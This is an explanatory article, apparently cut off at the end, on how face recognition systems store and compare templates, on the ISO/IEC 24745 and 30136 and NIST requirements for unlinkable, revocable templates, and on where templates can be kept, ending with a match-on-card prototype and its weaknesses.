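# Face recognition and biometric privacy: keeping templates unlinkable, revocable and out of third parties' hands

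## How a face recognition system stores and compares faces

Face recognition is the automated comparison of faces to establish who a person is. People use it to unlock phones, airlines use it to board passengers, and police use it to try to identify people in photographs. Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues began the work in the mid-1960s with a system in which a person marked points on each photograph and a computer compared 20 distances between them. According to the US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), today's method took hold after researchers at Facebook trained a deep neural network in 2014 on photographs of 4,030 people. Over the next decade, the industry largely replaced hand-designed measurements with such networks.

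Every face recognition system stores a numerical record, called a template, of each face it has to recognise. Biometric privacy depends mostly on who can obtain these templates and what they can do with them.

### From the camera to the database

Suppose Ana joins a gym that uses face recognition to unlock its door for members. The gym is the operator, the organisation that runs the application. A camera at the desk takes her picture. Software called the detector finds her face, turns it upright, crops it and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 by 112 pixels. Individual hairs and skin pores are not visible at that size.

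The square then goes into a neural network, which processes it in many layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a non-linear function to them. The last layer outputs the embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, 2026) uses embeddings of 512 numbers, a common length.

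The system compares faces by how close one whole list of numbers is to another. Usually no single number in a list represents the width of the nose or the colour of the eyes. Training makes this comparison work. The developer collects photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, labelled by identity, and adjusts the network's weights until it gives similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. Developers mostly do this in their own laboratories. An operator like the gym buys the finished network, and the shop next door may buy the same one.

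Enrolment is the moment when the gym stores Ana's embedding as her template. Many systems combine several embeddings first. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of the personal attributes that face embeddings give away, follows a standard recipe: scale the embedding of a photograph and that of its mirror image to length 1, add them, average over all the photographs of the person, and scale the result to length 1 again. (To scale a list to length 1, divide each number by the square root of the sum of the squares.)

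The gym has now handled four different things. The image is the photograph, and the embedding is what the network computed from it. The template is the version the gym keeps for later comparison, which in an unprotected system is the embedding itself. The identity record is the accompanying non-biometric information, such as Ana's name, address and membership number. Engineers often call any embedding a template, including one just computed from a face at the door. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the international standard on protecting biometric information, uses the word only for stored features. It also notes that operators often keep templates and identity records in separate databases, linked by a common identifier. A thief who copies only the template table then gets rows of numbers without names, though separating the databases protects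 people less than it may seem to.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

When Ana returns the next morning, the door camera takes a new image and the network computes a new embedding. It will differ from the stored one because the light, her expression, her head position and the camera noise have changed. So the last component, the comparator, scores how similar the two embeddings are. Vendors tend to keep the exact method secret, but the National Academies describe it as simple code that measures the distance or angle between two vectors.

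A common choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors. For vectors of length 1 it is just the sum of the products of matching entries. Three numbers are enough to show it. Let Ana's template be a = (0.6, 0.8, 0), her embedding at the door b = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a stranger's embedding c = (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1. Then

a · b = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96

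a · c = 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Angle | Decision at a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.96 | 16° | accept |
| a and c | 0.48 | 61° | reject |
| b and c | 0.36 | 69° | reject |

With 512 numbers, the sum has 512 terms and nothing else changes. Straight-line distance would order the pairs the same way, because for vectors of length 1 the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine.

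The operator sets the threshold, here 0.7, often on the vendor's advice. It has no natural value, because a score is not a probability and each vendor has its own scale. *Face Recognition*, by Grother (2026) of NIST, the US standards institute that runs the main public tests of face recognition, shows two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, with the scores of several algorithms. A 2024 algorithm gave 6,803.72 and a 2025 one gave 0.4118, and both were strong matches. A 2014 algorithm gave 0.562, which was a failed match despite being higher than the 2025 algorithm's score.

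Two error rates show what a threshold means in practice. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two captures of the same person that it wrongly rejects. If the gym lowered its threshold to 0.4, the system would accept the stranger as Ana, while raising it to 0.97 would keep Ana out. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but increases the FNMR, so an FNMR means little without the FMR measured at the same threshold.

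Good systems now make few errors of either kind on good photographs. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a vendor's summary of NIST's results as of October 2026, reports a test that pairs visa photographs with border photographs. At an FMR of one in a million, the best algorithm missed 0.14% of true pairs, and the median across developers was 0.78%. Pictures from unattended kiosks, with heads tilted down and faces partly out of frame, are much harder to match. On these, the best algorithm missed 3.34% and the median was 13.17%, even at a looser FMR of one in 100,000.

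The FMR also depends on whose faces the system compares, so any single quoted FMR applies to a particular mix of people. Grother reports that a 2023 algorithm, using the same threshold worldwide, falsely matched about one pair in 16,000 among men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland and about one in 72 among women over 65 born in Nigeria.

### One claimed identity, or a whole database

If Ana taps a membership card and then looks at the camera, the system compares her face with one template to check that she is the member she claims to be. This is called verification. If she only looks at the camera, the system has to search every member's template for hers. This is called identification, and a false match is more likely because the system makes many more comparisons.

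A person who is not in a database of N templates avoids a false match only if all N comparisons are correct, so the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or roughly N × FMR when that product is small. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against a list of 500 known cheats at an FMR of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of a false alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five false alarms. At the same FMR, each search of a database of 12 million would produce about 12 false matches on average. Operators of large databases therefore raise the threshold and accept more misses, although in some algorithms the false alarm rate stays roughly constant as the database grows.

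Police investigators usually work without a threshold. Their software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, whether or not the right person is in the database, and an officer decides whether any of them match. The National Academies calculate that an officer who wrongly accepts 1% of non-matching faces has about a 40% chance of making a mistake on a list of 50 candidates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts, as of March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a misidentification by face recognition. One was of Porcha Woodruff, who was detained for 11 hours while eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

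### How ordinary comparison links two databases

Suppose Ana also joins a pharmacy's loyalty scheme, and the pharmacy bought the same network as the gym. The gym stores a with her name, address and the hours she visits. The pharmacy stores her new template, b, with a list of her purchases but, as a precaution, without her name.

Anyone who has both tables can multiply a by b, get 0.96, and conclude that the two rows belong to one person. They don't need a photograph, a password or a copy of the network. The purchases are now linked to Ana's name and address, so the pharmacy's precautions have not protected her.

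Whole databases can be linked in the same way. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 customers, and 1,000 people are customers of both. Comparing every row in one database with every row in the other takes 100 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. With an FMR of one in a million and an FNMR of 1%, this produces 990 correct links and about 100 false ones. A stricter threshold would remove many of the false ones. Linking uses the same comparison as recognition, so the more accurately a network recognizes a gym's members at the door, the more accurately it can link them to other databases.

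Measurements on real systems support this. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025), a study of biometrics for aid distribution, reports linkability on a scale from 0 (unlinkable) to 1 (fully linkable). Unprotected face templates scored towards the upper end, while templates protected by a transform scored about a tenth as much.

Embeddings can be compared directly only if they come from the same network. When *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) directly compared embeddings from different networks, the search found the right person about 2% of the time, close to chance. Using different networks offers less protection than this result suggests, because a simple mathematical conversion from one network's embeddings to another's restores most of the matches.

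A snoop does not always need a second database, either. They can run Ana's portrait from her employer's website through the pharmacy's network to get another embedding close to b, then search the nameless table for the closest match and find her row.

### Why a face is not like a password

Websites limit the damage from password theft in two ways that don't work for faces. They store only a hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is impractical to reverse, and they have users choose a new password after a breach.

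Hashing works for passwords because a password is exactly the same each time its owner types it, whereas two captures of a face always differ. A hash function turns a tiny difference in the input into a completely different output, so Ana's a and b would give two unrelated hashes. *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems* (Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel, 2021) explains that this makes comparing hashed templates practically impossible. Storing plain embeddings instead is more like storing readable passwords. An attacker can estimate sex, race and age from an embedding, and can even reconstruct an approximate picture of the face.

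ISO/IEC point out that people who need to replace a biometric can at most enrol another finger or the other eye; a face has no such spare. A face also stays recognisable for a long time. In the NIST results that Neurotechnology summarises, the median algorithm missed only 0.61% of pairs of police mugshots showing the same person 12 or more years apart, at an FMR of one in 100,000. Children's faces change faster. In Grother's talk, one algorithm's searches ten years later missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whose enrolment photograph dated from their early teens. Even so, a template stolen from a 14-year-old would probably match that person as an adult.

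A face is also publicly visible. Grother rates face images as easy to obtain, from social media, a conference page, an ID card or a street camera, and fingerprints and irises as difficult. The template still needs guarding because it connects the public face to a private record. Ana's portrait on a website does not reveal that she uses this pharmacy or what she buys there.

Finally, Ana has to use the same face at the gym, the pharmacy, her bank and the airport, whereas she could use a different password for each.

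### Three requirements and the harms behind them

The first requirement, unlinkability, is that nobody should be able to tell that templates in two different applications come from the same person. It is meant to prevent tracking like that in Ana's example, where a data broker buys both tables and learns which medicines the woman at a particular address takes.

An operator should also be able to cancel a template (revocability) and issue new ones from the same face that neither match the old one nor can be linked to it (renewability). These abilities limit impersonation. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues list deepfakes and spoofing, the presentation of a fake face to the camera, among the uses of leaked face data. If a thief gets into Ana's account by replaying her stolen template and the gym cannot cancel it, the thief can get in again for as long as she is a member.

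The last requirement is to keep templates away from third parties, meaning anyone other than Ana and the gym: the software vendor, the cloud host, a buyer, the police, a thief. When a face recognition system runs in the cloud, the provider already has the faces its customers upload, and the National Academies note that only the contract limits what it may do with them. A template that is passed on can end up on a watchlist, and any passing stranger could then be falsely matched to it. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used a watchlist system to spot alleged shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists writes that customers faced accusations and bans because of false matches, and that an 11-year-old girl was searched. Federal regulators later barred the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

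## What the ISO standards require of a stored face template

These requirements usually come from ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard mentioned earlier, which covers fingerprints, irises and voices as well as faces. Its current edition dates from February 2022 and replaced *Information technology — Security techniques — Biometric information protection* (2011). Both editions are written around the "biometric reference", a wider term than template. It covers anything a system stores about a person's body for later comparison, including a plain photograph like the one on a passport chip. The same requirements would apply if Ana's gym kept her photograph instead of her embedding.

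ISO/IEC define unlinkability to mean that two or more references "cannot be linked to each other or to the subject(s)" they came from. Under the second condition, nobody should be able to work out that the pharmacy's nameless template is Ana's.

A transform that turns face data into a stored reference is irreversible if knowledge of the reference "cannot be used to determine any information about the generative biometric data", meaning the original image or embedding.

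### Cancelling a template and replacing it

Revocability is the "ability to prevent future successful verification of a specific biometric reference" and of the identity record that goes with it. A blocklist can be enough, since ISO/IEC note that a system may reject people for being on a revocation list. The definition does not require that the person gets a new template.

Renewability is the ability to create "multiple, unlinkable transformed biometric references" from one person, each of which can still be used to recognise the person without revealing anything about the original reference.

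A system may be able to revoke a template but not renew it, or the reverse. Suppose the gym stores plain embeddings, and a thief copies Ana's template, a = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The gym deletes it and enrols her again, which gives b = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The gym has revoked a, since no door compares anything with it any more. But if the thief can feed a into the system as though it came from the camera, it scores 0.96 against b and the door opens. Suppose instead that the gym can issue fresh, unlinkable templates, but a side door uses its own offline copy of the old database. The gym can renew Ana's template, but the stolen one will still open the side door.

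Researchers use "revocability," "renewability" and "unlinkability" less strictly than ISO/IEC does. *IDFace* (2025), which presents an encrypted face identification system, lists "revocability" among its security requirements but describes it as renewing a template from the same biometric, which ISO/IEC calls renewability. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel treat renewability and unlinkability as a single criterion. Gomez-Barrero (2025), in *ISO/IEC 30136 Performance Testing of Template Protection Schemes*, separates them, applying unlinkability to several applications running at once and renewability to reissuing a template after a compromise. A buyer who reads "revocable" on a data sheet should ask whether the vendor can issue a new template or only block the old one.

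### The architecture: encoder, recoder and comparator

ISO/IEC describe storing a "renewable biometric reference" in place of the embedding. This reference usually has two parts. The pseudonymous identifier is a protected stand-in for the person that has no meaning outside its own application. The auxiliary data is extra data about the person that the system may need to reproduce the identifier later. An operator can store the two parts in different places.

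A companion standard on testing, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Performance testing of biometric template protection schemes* (2018), known as ISO/IEC 30136, sets out the process as three algorithms:

1. At enrolment, the encoder takes the embedding x and some random input, and outputs auxiliary data α and a pseudonymous identifier π. The system stores α and π but not x.
2. At the door, the recoder takes α and a fresh embedding x′, and outputs a second identifier π′.
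3. The comparator scores how similar π and π′ are.

A toy scheme in which a face is a single number from 0 to 99 shows how this can work. Say Ana enrols at x = 62. The encoder picks a random multiple of ten, say 30, as a secret. It stores the difference, α = 62 − 30 = 32, and a hash of the secret as π. The next morning the camera gives x′ = 64. The recoder computes 64 − 32 = 32, rounds it to the nearest multiple of ten, which is 30, and hashes that. The hashes agree and the door opens. A stranger at 85 gives 85 − 32 = 53, which rounds to 50, and the hashes differ. The rounding absorbs the small day-to-day changes that make ordinary hashing useless for faces. (A real scheme needs a much longer secret. Here a thief could hash all ten possible values and see which one fits.)

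This toy scheme follows the architecture exactly but still fails the unlinkability requirement. Because the secret is a multiple of ten, α here ends in the same digit as x. If the pharmacy enrols Ana at 64 with the secret 50, it stores α = 14. The last digits, 2 and 4, are close. One such match is weak evidence, but if 512 numbers agreed this way, anyone with both sets of auxiliary data could be fairly sure they came from one person.

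Many schemes also use a secret key. Busch (2012), in *ISO/IEC Standard 24745*, calls such secrets "supplementary data". The system needs them at both enrolment and verification but does not store them with the templates. They may be something the person knows or carries, or a secret belonging to the application. A thief who copies the whole template database therefore gets any auxiliary data kept there, but should not get the supplementary data.

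### Why ordinary encryption does not count

ISO/IEC add a note that encrypted biometric data is not a pseudonymous identifier if the cipher "allows retrieval of the plain-text data before comparison". This excludes the familiar design in which the operator encrypts the database and decrypts each template when someone arrives at the door. Rane (2014), in *Performance Testing of Biometric Template Protection Schemes*, counts this design as conventional biometrics and notes that an attacker who monitors the authentication can see the decrypted template. This encryption still protects the templates if someone steals the disk, but anyone with the decryption keys can link the gym's and the pharmacy's records by decrypting both tables to recover a and b.

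The 2011 version of the note lacked the words "before comparison". Read literally, it excluded any cipher that can be reversed, including homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate a similarity score from encrypted embeddings without decrypting them first. The 2022 wording does not exclude it. The operator still has to guard the decryption key, because Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel warn that anyone who obtains it can recover the templates completely.

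### What changed between the editions

ISO/IEC describe one of the main changes in 2022 as "more explicit enforcement of irreversibility and unlinkability". The two sets of definitions show where this happened and where ISO/IEC loosened or dropped something.

| Subject | 2011 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Several templates made from one person | must be "independent" | must be "unlinkable" |
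| Renewable biometric reference | no irreversibility condition | must fulfil irreversibility |
| Encrypted data is not a pseudonymous identifier | if the cipher allows decryption | if the cipher allows decryption before comparison |
| Information in the identifier that allows recovery of the face data | the identifier "does not contain" it | the identifier "should not contain" it |
| Models of where to store and compare | 8 | 11 |
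| Regulatory and policy requirements | a clause of their own | no such clause |
| "Biometric information privacy" | defined as a right | not defined |

The first change closes a gap. In the toy scheme, a vendor could have argued that the gym's and the pharmacy's templates were independent because the two drew their secrets independently, even though the templates were still linkable.

The last change removed the 2011 ISO/IEC definition that gave people a "right to control the collection, transfer, use, storage, archiving, disposal and renewal" of their own biometric information. The 2022 edition has tighter technical definitions, but it doesn't define a right for Ana to decide who receives her template. ISO/IEC list the "removal of non-compliant requirements related to jurisdictions" among the changes, which suggests that they meant to leave such matters to national law.

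### No working template reveals nothing

No working template can meet the literal definition of irreversibility against every attacker. A template used to recognise Ana has to give a different result for her face than for most others. So anyone who has the template and can run the comparison can try a face and learn whether it resembles hers, which is information about the face data.

A match can reveal quite a lot of information about a face. At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, it rules out all but about one in a million of the possible faces, which is about 20 bits of information (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9). A thief who had no idea whose template it was could try random faces and expect a match after about a million tries. Rane points out that an informed attacker's success rate is at least as high as the FMR.

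A thief with a list of candidates needs far fewer tries. If the thief knows that a nameless pharmacy template belongs to one of a firm's 500 employees, they can quickly test it against all the portraits on the firm's website and will rarely get a false match. A correct match also defeats the second half of unlinkability, because it connects the template to a named person.

A designer cannot remove this test without removing recognition, but can make it hard for a thief to run. If every comparison needs a key held on a separate server, someone who steals only the database cannot check any guesses, and the server can limit how many guesses anyone else makes. The security argument in *IDFace* likewise assumes that the attacker has the encrypted database and the public key but not the secret key, so the stored data looks like random strings to them. If a scheme has no secret, a thief with the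 database and the software can run the same comparisons as the real system.

ISO/IEC 30136 is more practical. It measures irreversibility by the "degree of difficulty faced by an adversary" who tries to recreate the original data. Under this standard, stored data "may reveal partial information about the features", provided that it is not enough to reconstruct the person's biometric characteristics. A claim of irreversibility therefore means little until the vendor specifies what the attacker has stolen, whether they can run comparisons, and how many guesses they get.

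### Where third-party access comes in

ISO/IEC 24745 covers restricted third-party access in three places. It lists confidentiality as both a security requirement (6.1.1) and a privacy requirement (7.2.3), and it covers disclosure to a third party under "transfer" (7.3.2), one of the stages in the life of biometric data. "Restricted third-party access" is not an ISO/IEC term, and the standard's 38 definitions include neither "third party" nor "confidentiality".

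Busch quotes the 2011 wording, in which confidentiality protects information against "unauthorized access or disclosure" as a security requirement and references against "an unauthorized outsider" as a privacy requirement. Both versions depend on who is authorised. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a survey of the field, likewise summarises confidentiality as making the reference available to authorised entities and protecting it from others.

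This clearly covers a thief, but it does not settle whether the gym may authorise its software vendor, or a data broker, to have Ana's template. Contracts and laws mostly govern such transfers. The answer matters less if templates are unlinkable. If the gym and the pharmacy both sold properly protected templates to the same broker, the broker would have two identifiers with no meaning outside their own systems and could not use them to join the two records.

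The ISO/IEC standard requires integrity as well as secrecy for stored templates. An intruder who replaces Ana's template with one of their own face can get in as Ana without reading hers. For this reason, the standard also sets requirements for securely binding each template to its identity record.

### The standard for testing, and its revision

For performance testing, ISO/IEC 24745 refers to ISO/IEC 30136, which distinguishes two kinds of damage. In a "secrecy compromise", an attacker gets recognised as Ana, perhaps without learning anything about her face. In a "privacy compromise", the attacker learns part of her face data but may not be able to get through the door. A scheme can resist one and not the other, so an evaluation has to cover both.

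The measures include how much the protection reduces accuracy, how often attacks succeed, how much information leaks, and how much storage each person needs. Another is template diversity, the expected number of independent protected templates that a scheme can make from one person's data. It indicates how many times an operator could replace Ana's template.

Rane traces ISO/IEC 30136 to a US presentation at a committee meeting in 2010, followed by formal approval of the project in 2013. ISO/IEC published the standard in March 2018. In 2012, Busch hoped for a public competition to choose one standard protection algorithm, as had happened for the encryption standard AES, and argued that this would first need a testing standard. ISO/IEC 30136 does not prescribe any protection scheme or cover the testing of traditional encryption.

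ISO/IEC 30136 is weakest on unlinkability. It sets requirements for measuring and reporting accuracy, successful attacks and leaked information, but offers only guidance on diversity and unlinkability. While the standard was still in preparation, Gomez-Barrero and colleagues complained in *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems* (2023) that it included no standardised measure of unlinkability, and proposed a linkability score from 0 to 1 called D_sys. Gomez-Barrero is now editing the standard's revision, according to a notice from her research group, BioML (*The revision of ISO/IEC 30136 has started!*, 2024), and she reported in 2025 that the revision includes the measure.

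The second edition was still a draft in 2026. *Information technology*, the project record from the German standards institute DIN, gives a start date of 15 January 2024 and lists two drafts. The first, from February 2026, kept the old title. The second, from May, replaced "Performance testing" in the title with "Evaluation and testing", and DIN took public comments on it until 20 August 2026. The 2018 edition remains the published one, although ISO/IEC already mark it as due for revision.

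ISO/IEC 30136:2018 cites the 2011 edition of 24745 by date, so an evaluation under it relies on the older text, in which renewed templates only had to be "independent". ISO/IEC 24745:2022 cites 30136 without a date, so the new edition of 30136 will apply automatically once it comes out. A contract should therefore give each standard's year as well as its number.

### What NIST asks for

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025) set rules for logging in to US government services online. They have become stricter about accuracy and spoofing but less strict about template protection.

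The operator may use a face only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key, and must always offer an alternative that does not use biometrics. The false match rate must be one in 10,000 or better in every demographic group, whereas the previous revision allowed one in 1,000. The operator must also now detect spoofed faces, which the previous revision only recommended. NIST prefers comparison on the user's own device, because an attack on a central system can affect more people. An operator that compares faces centrally must authenticate the sensor or device before capture, send all biometric data over an authenticated protected channel, and apply "appropriate controls (e.g., encryption and access controls)".

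In the previous revision, NIST also required operators that compared biometrics centrally to implement "biometric revocation, referred to as biometric template protection in ISO/IEC 24745". NIST omitted this from the 2025 list of requirements for central comparison. In both revisions, NIST says that template protection could make biometrics revocable, much as passwords are, but that few such products are available.

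An agency could therefore meet the 2025 list by keeping plain embeddings in an encrypted database and decrypting them for each comparison, although ISO/IEC do not accept embeddings stored this way as pseudonymous identifiers. BIO-key, a biometrics vendor, defends this kind of design in a comment on NIST's draft. It calls revocable biometrics "superfluous" if operators encrypt data properly in storage and in transit and keep identities separate from biometric records. This argument has some force for logging in, because a stolen template is hard to use if the sensor is trustworthy and detects spoofs. It does not address linking, since two operators who can decrypt their own tables can still compare them.

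Limits on login attempts do not help with a stolen template either. NIST requires a system to disable biometric login after at most 50 consecutive failures, or 100 if it has adequate spoof detection. At an FMR of one in 10,000, the chance that any of 50 different strangers would get into Ana's account is about 0.5%. A thief who has her decrypted template and the software can make unlimited guesses on their own computer, and would need about 10,000 on average.

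### What a claim of conformity proves

ISO/IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and a vendor can declare conformity without an outside check. A declaration of conformity with ISO/IEC 24745 is also hard to interpret, because the standard has no conformance clause and deals with everything from collection to disposal. Sources differ on whether the standard requires or only recommends its central provision, so the wording needs checking. Busch quotes the first edition as saying that stored references "shall not be linkable across applications or databases", while *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems* has "should not be linkable". In ISO/IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

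The conformance clause in ISO/IEC 30136 applies to evaluations of protection schemes, not to the schemes themselves. A scheme that leaks badly can have a conforming evaluation, as long as the evaluators measured and reported the leak correctly. The useful parts of an evaluation are the results and the attacker the evaluators assumed. Such results were scarce in 2021, when Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel surveyed face template protection methods and found that, for most of them, the developers had supported renewability and unlinkability only with a verbal argument, not a proof or an experiment.

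An outside assessment is better evidence, but only about the criteria the assessor used. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has released criteria for the new NIST guidelines. Those guidelines no longer require template protection for central comparison, so a certificate against them would not show that an operator's templates are unlinkable or renewable.

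Security evaluators have a further standard, ISO/IEC 19792, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — General principles, requirements and guidance*, updated in June 2025. It covers leaked biometric data, account deactivation and the removal of enrolled people, but leaves out non-biometric matters such as requirements on databases and communication channels. ISO/IEC 24745 similarly leaves out general key management, so a vendor could follow its rules on templates and still keep the key on the same server as the templates, where one break-in would expose both.

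## Deciding where templates are kept and compared

An operator has to decide early on which machines will store the templates and which will compare them. This choice settles who could obtain a template at all, since nobody can steal one from a machine that never had it. The comparing machine normally needs the stored template and the fresh embedding in readable form at the same moment, so whoever controls that machine can copy both. (Schemes that compare encrypted data are an exception.)

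### The eleven models in ISO/IEC 24745

The ISO/IEC standard distinguishes between a server, a client and a token. A token is a physical device, such as a smart card, a USB stick or the chip in an e-passport, that stores a template and sometimes also compares it. The standard's 11 models combine these locations, and "distributed" means that several machines share the storage or comparison.

| Template stored on | Compared on server | Compared on client | Compared on token | Comparison distributed |
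|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | A | C | | I |
| Client | | D | | |
| Token | B | E | F | J |
| Token and server | G | | | |
| Token and client | | H | | |
| Distributed (general case) | | | | K |

You can't tell from a model's letter who owns the machines. The standard's defined terms do not include "client", and model D could describe either Ana's own phone or a unit on the gym's door that holds every member's template. The next table therefore sorts the models by who controls the template.

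| Where the template is | Who sees the image and fresh embedding | Who sees the template and any key | What one breach exposes | If the device is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's server (A, C) | Operator and any host it uses | The same parties | Everyone enrolled | The person has nothing to lose |
| Personal device (D) | Only the device | Only the device | One person | Use a passcode, then enrol again |
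| Card, compared elsewhere (B, E) | Operator | Operator, at each visit | One person per card, or everyone who uses a hacked reader | New card, enrol again |
| Card that does the comparing (F) | Operator's reader | Only the card | One template per card; a hacked reader gets fresh embeddings | New card, enrol again |
| Split storage, one comparing machine (G, H) | The comparing machine | The comparing machine, briefly | One share, ideally useless alone | Enrol again |
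| Distributed comparison (I, J, K) | Whoever runs the camera | Depends on the protocol; ideally nobody sees everything | Depends on which machine | Enrol again if the device held a share |

A simple way to split storage is for the gym to add a random number to each number in Ana's embedding, keep the sums on its server and put the random numbers on her card. If the random numbers come from a wide enough range, neither list reveals much without the other. But the machine that compares faces subtracts the random numbers from the sums, so it still has access to the whole template.

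In every row except the personal device, the operator's camera sees Ana's face. A dishonest gym could compute a new embedding from the picture at each visit and keep it. Cards therefore protect people from the theft of stored templates, because an honest operator has no database to lose, but they can't stop an operator that wants to collect faces.

### What encrypting the database achieves

Encryption at rest, in which the operator decrypts each template to compare it, protects against a stolen disk or backup but not against whoever runs the comparison. To work out that a · b is 0.96, the gym's server needs the numbers 0.6, 0.8 and 0, so it has to decrypt Ana's template. The gym's administrator can then read the template, as can a cloud host that controls the machine, a vendor's engineer with sufficient remote access, or an intruder who has taken over the server. They may not need to find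 the key, because they can have the software decrypt templates as it does for every visitor.

Identification makes this worse because the server needs everyone's template instead of just Ana's, and a fast system will probably keep the whole list decrypted in memory. For 10,000 members, with templates of 512 four-byte numbers, the list is about 20 megabytes, which an intruder could copy in seconds. Keeping names and templates in separate databases with different keys doesn't stop someone who controls both keys.

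Operators do not always know who has this kind of access. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* (Kimery, 2026) reports on an official audit of face recognition checkpoints at US airports. The auditors found that a vendor could access and extract images of travellers' passports and driving licences without the TSA's knowledge. Encryption at rest has the same limit for templates as for these images.

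### Comparing on the person's own phone

Phone face unlock keeps the camera, the template and the comparator in a device the person carries. Apple's Face ID is an example of model D. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the camera projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face to make a depth map, and also takes a flat infrared image. The phone digitally signs this data and sends it to the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of the chip. A neural network there computes an embedding, and the Secure Enclave compares it with templates that cover a variety of poses. An app that asks for a face check gets the match result but no face data.

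Apple's *Facial matching security* says that the phone discards each image as soon as it has computed the embedding. The phone keeps the embeddings from enrolment and some from later unlock attempts, never sends them to Apple, and leaves them out of backups. The Secure Enclave has no storage of its own, so it keeps its data in protected form on attached storage. Apple designed the enclave to keep data secret even if an attacker takes over the core of the phone's operating system, according to *The Secure Enclave*.

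This is still encryption at rest, since the Secure Enclave presumably decrypts the templates to compare them. But Ana owns the device that decrypts them, and it holds no one else's database. The protection comes from keeping the templates out of reach. If someone extracted Ana's templates from two of her phones, nothing in Apple's account suggests they would be unlinkable.

Because the face data is not in backups, Ana has to enrol again if she loses her phone. The passcode is the fallback, so anyone who knows it can unlock the phone without a matching face. If a face narrowly fails to match and the user then enters the passcode, Face ID may update the template by adding a new capture to the enrolled data. A sister who looks very much like Ana and knows her passcode might get her own face accepted this way.

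The gym could put a digital pass in its app that opens only after the phone's own face check. The gym would then have no templates to leak, sell or link. However, it would only know that the face matched one enrolled on that phone, so if Ana set up her pass on a friend's phone, the door would open for the friend. A gym may accept that risk, but an airline has to know who is boarding, so it needs a template that someone has checked against an identity document.

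### Comparing on a card

A smart card can store and compare a template for someone who has no suitable phone, though smart cards have little memory and usually no camera. *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates* (Ganmati, Afdel and Koutti, 2025) presents a prototype that shrinks the template to 64 or 128 bits.

A terminal takes the picture and computes the embedding. It subtracts the average embedding, keeps the 64 or 128 directions in which faces vary most, and rotates the result. It then replaces each number with 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, (0.3, −0.1, −0.6, 0.2) becomes 1001. If the next day's capture gives (0.2, 0.1, −0.5, 0.3), the code is 1101. The card counts the bits that differ, here one, and accepts if the count is no higher than a threshold, such as 23 out of 64. A 64-bit template takes 8 bytes, compared with about 2,000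 for an ordinary embedding.

Ganmati and colleagues tested the codes on 412 photographs of 55 people from a collection of celebrity images. They used two photographs of each person for enrolment and the other 302 for testing.

| Measure | 64 bits | 128 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate (where FMR and FNMR are the same) | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| True matches missed at an FMR of 1% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
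| True matches missed at an FMR of 0.1% | 29.1% | 34.5% |

These error rates are high. At an FMR of 1%, the card would reject its owner about one time in six, and one stranger in 100 could use a card they found. The figures are also imprecise. For almost the same FMR, Ganmati and colleagues elsewhere give miss rates of 19.2% and 20.9%, and they got 16.1% and 12.8% when they simulated complete card transactions. Comparing each of the 302 photographs with the templates of the 54 other people gives about 16,300 pairs of different people. At the FMR of one in 10,000 that NIST requires, fewer than two of these pairs would match, which is too few to measure. Ganmati and colleagues also don't report the full embeddings' error rates on the same photographs, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from shrinking them.

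The calculated time over the slowest connection is 44 to 52 milliseconds. This was not measured on a card, but speed is unlikely to be the problem.

#### Decisions without scores

The card returns only "accept" or "reject". This is meant to stop hill-climbing, in which an attacker uses similarity scores to repeatedly improve a guess. If a card holding a 64-bit template returned the number of differing bits, an attacker could recover the whole template in 65 tries by sending any code, then flipping one bit at a time and checking whether the number rose or fell.

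An attacker can still recover the template if the card withholds the score. About one random code in 60 differs from the template in 23 bits or fewer, which is close enough for the card to accept it. The attacker can then flip bits in that code until it differs in exactly 23, the most the card allows. From there, the card accepts the code if the attacker flips a wrong bit and rejects it if the attacker flips a correct one, so 64 more tries reveal the template. The attack would take roughly 130 tries, or about six seconds at the estimated speed.

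The card therefore needs either a limit on failed attempts, like the one on PIN entry, or a way to refuse codes from unauthorised terminals, but Ganmati and colleagues make both optional.

#### One rotation per application

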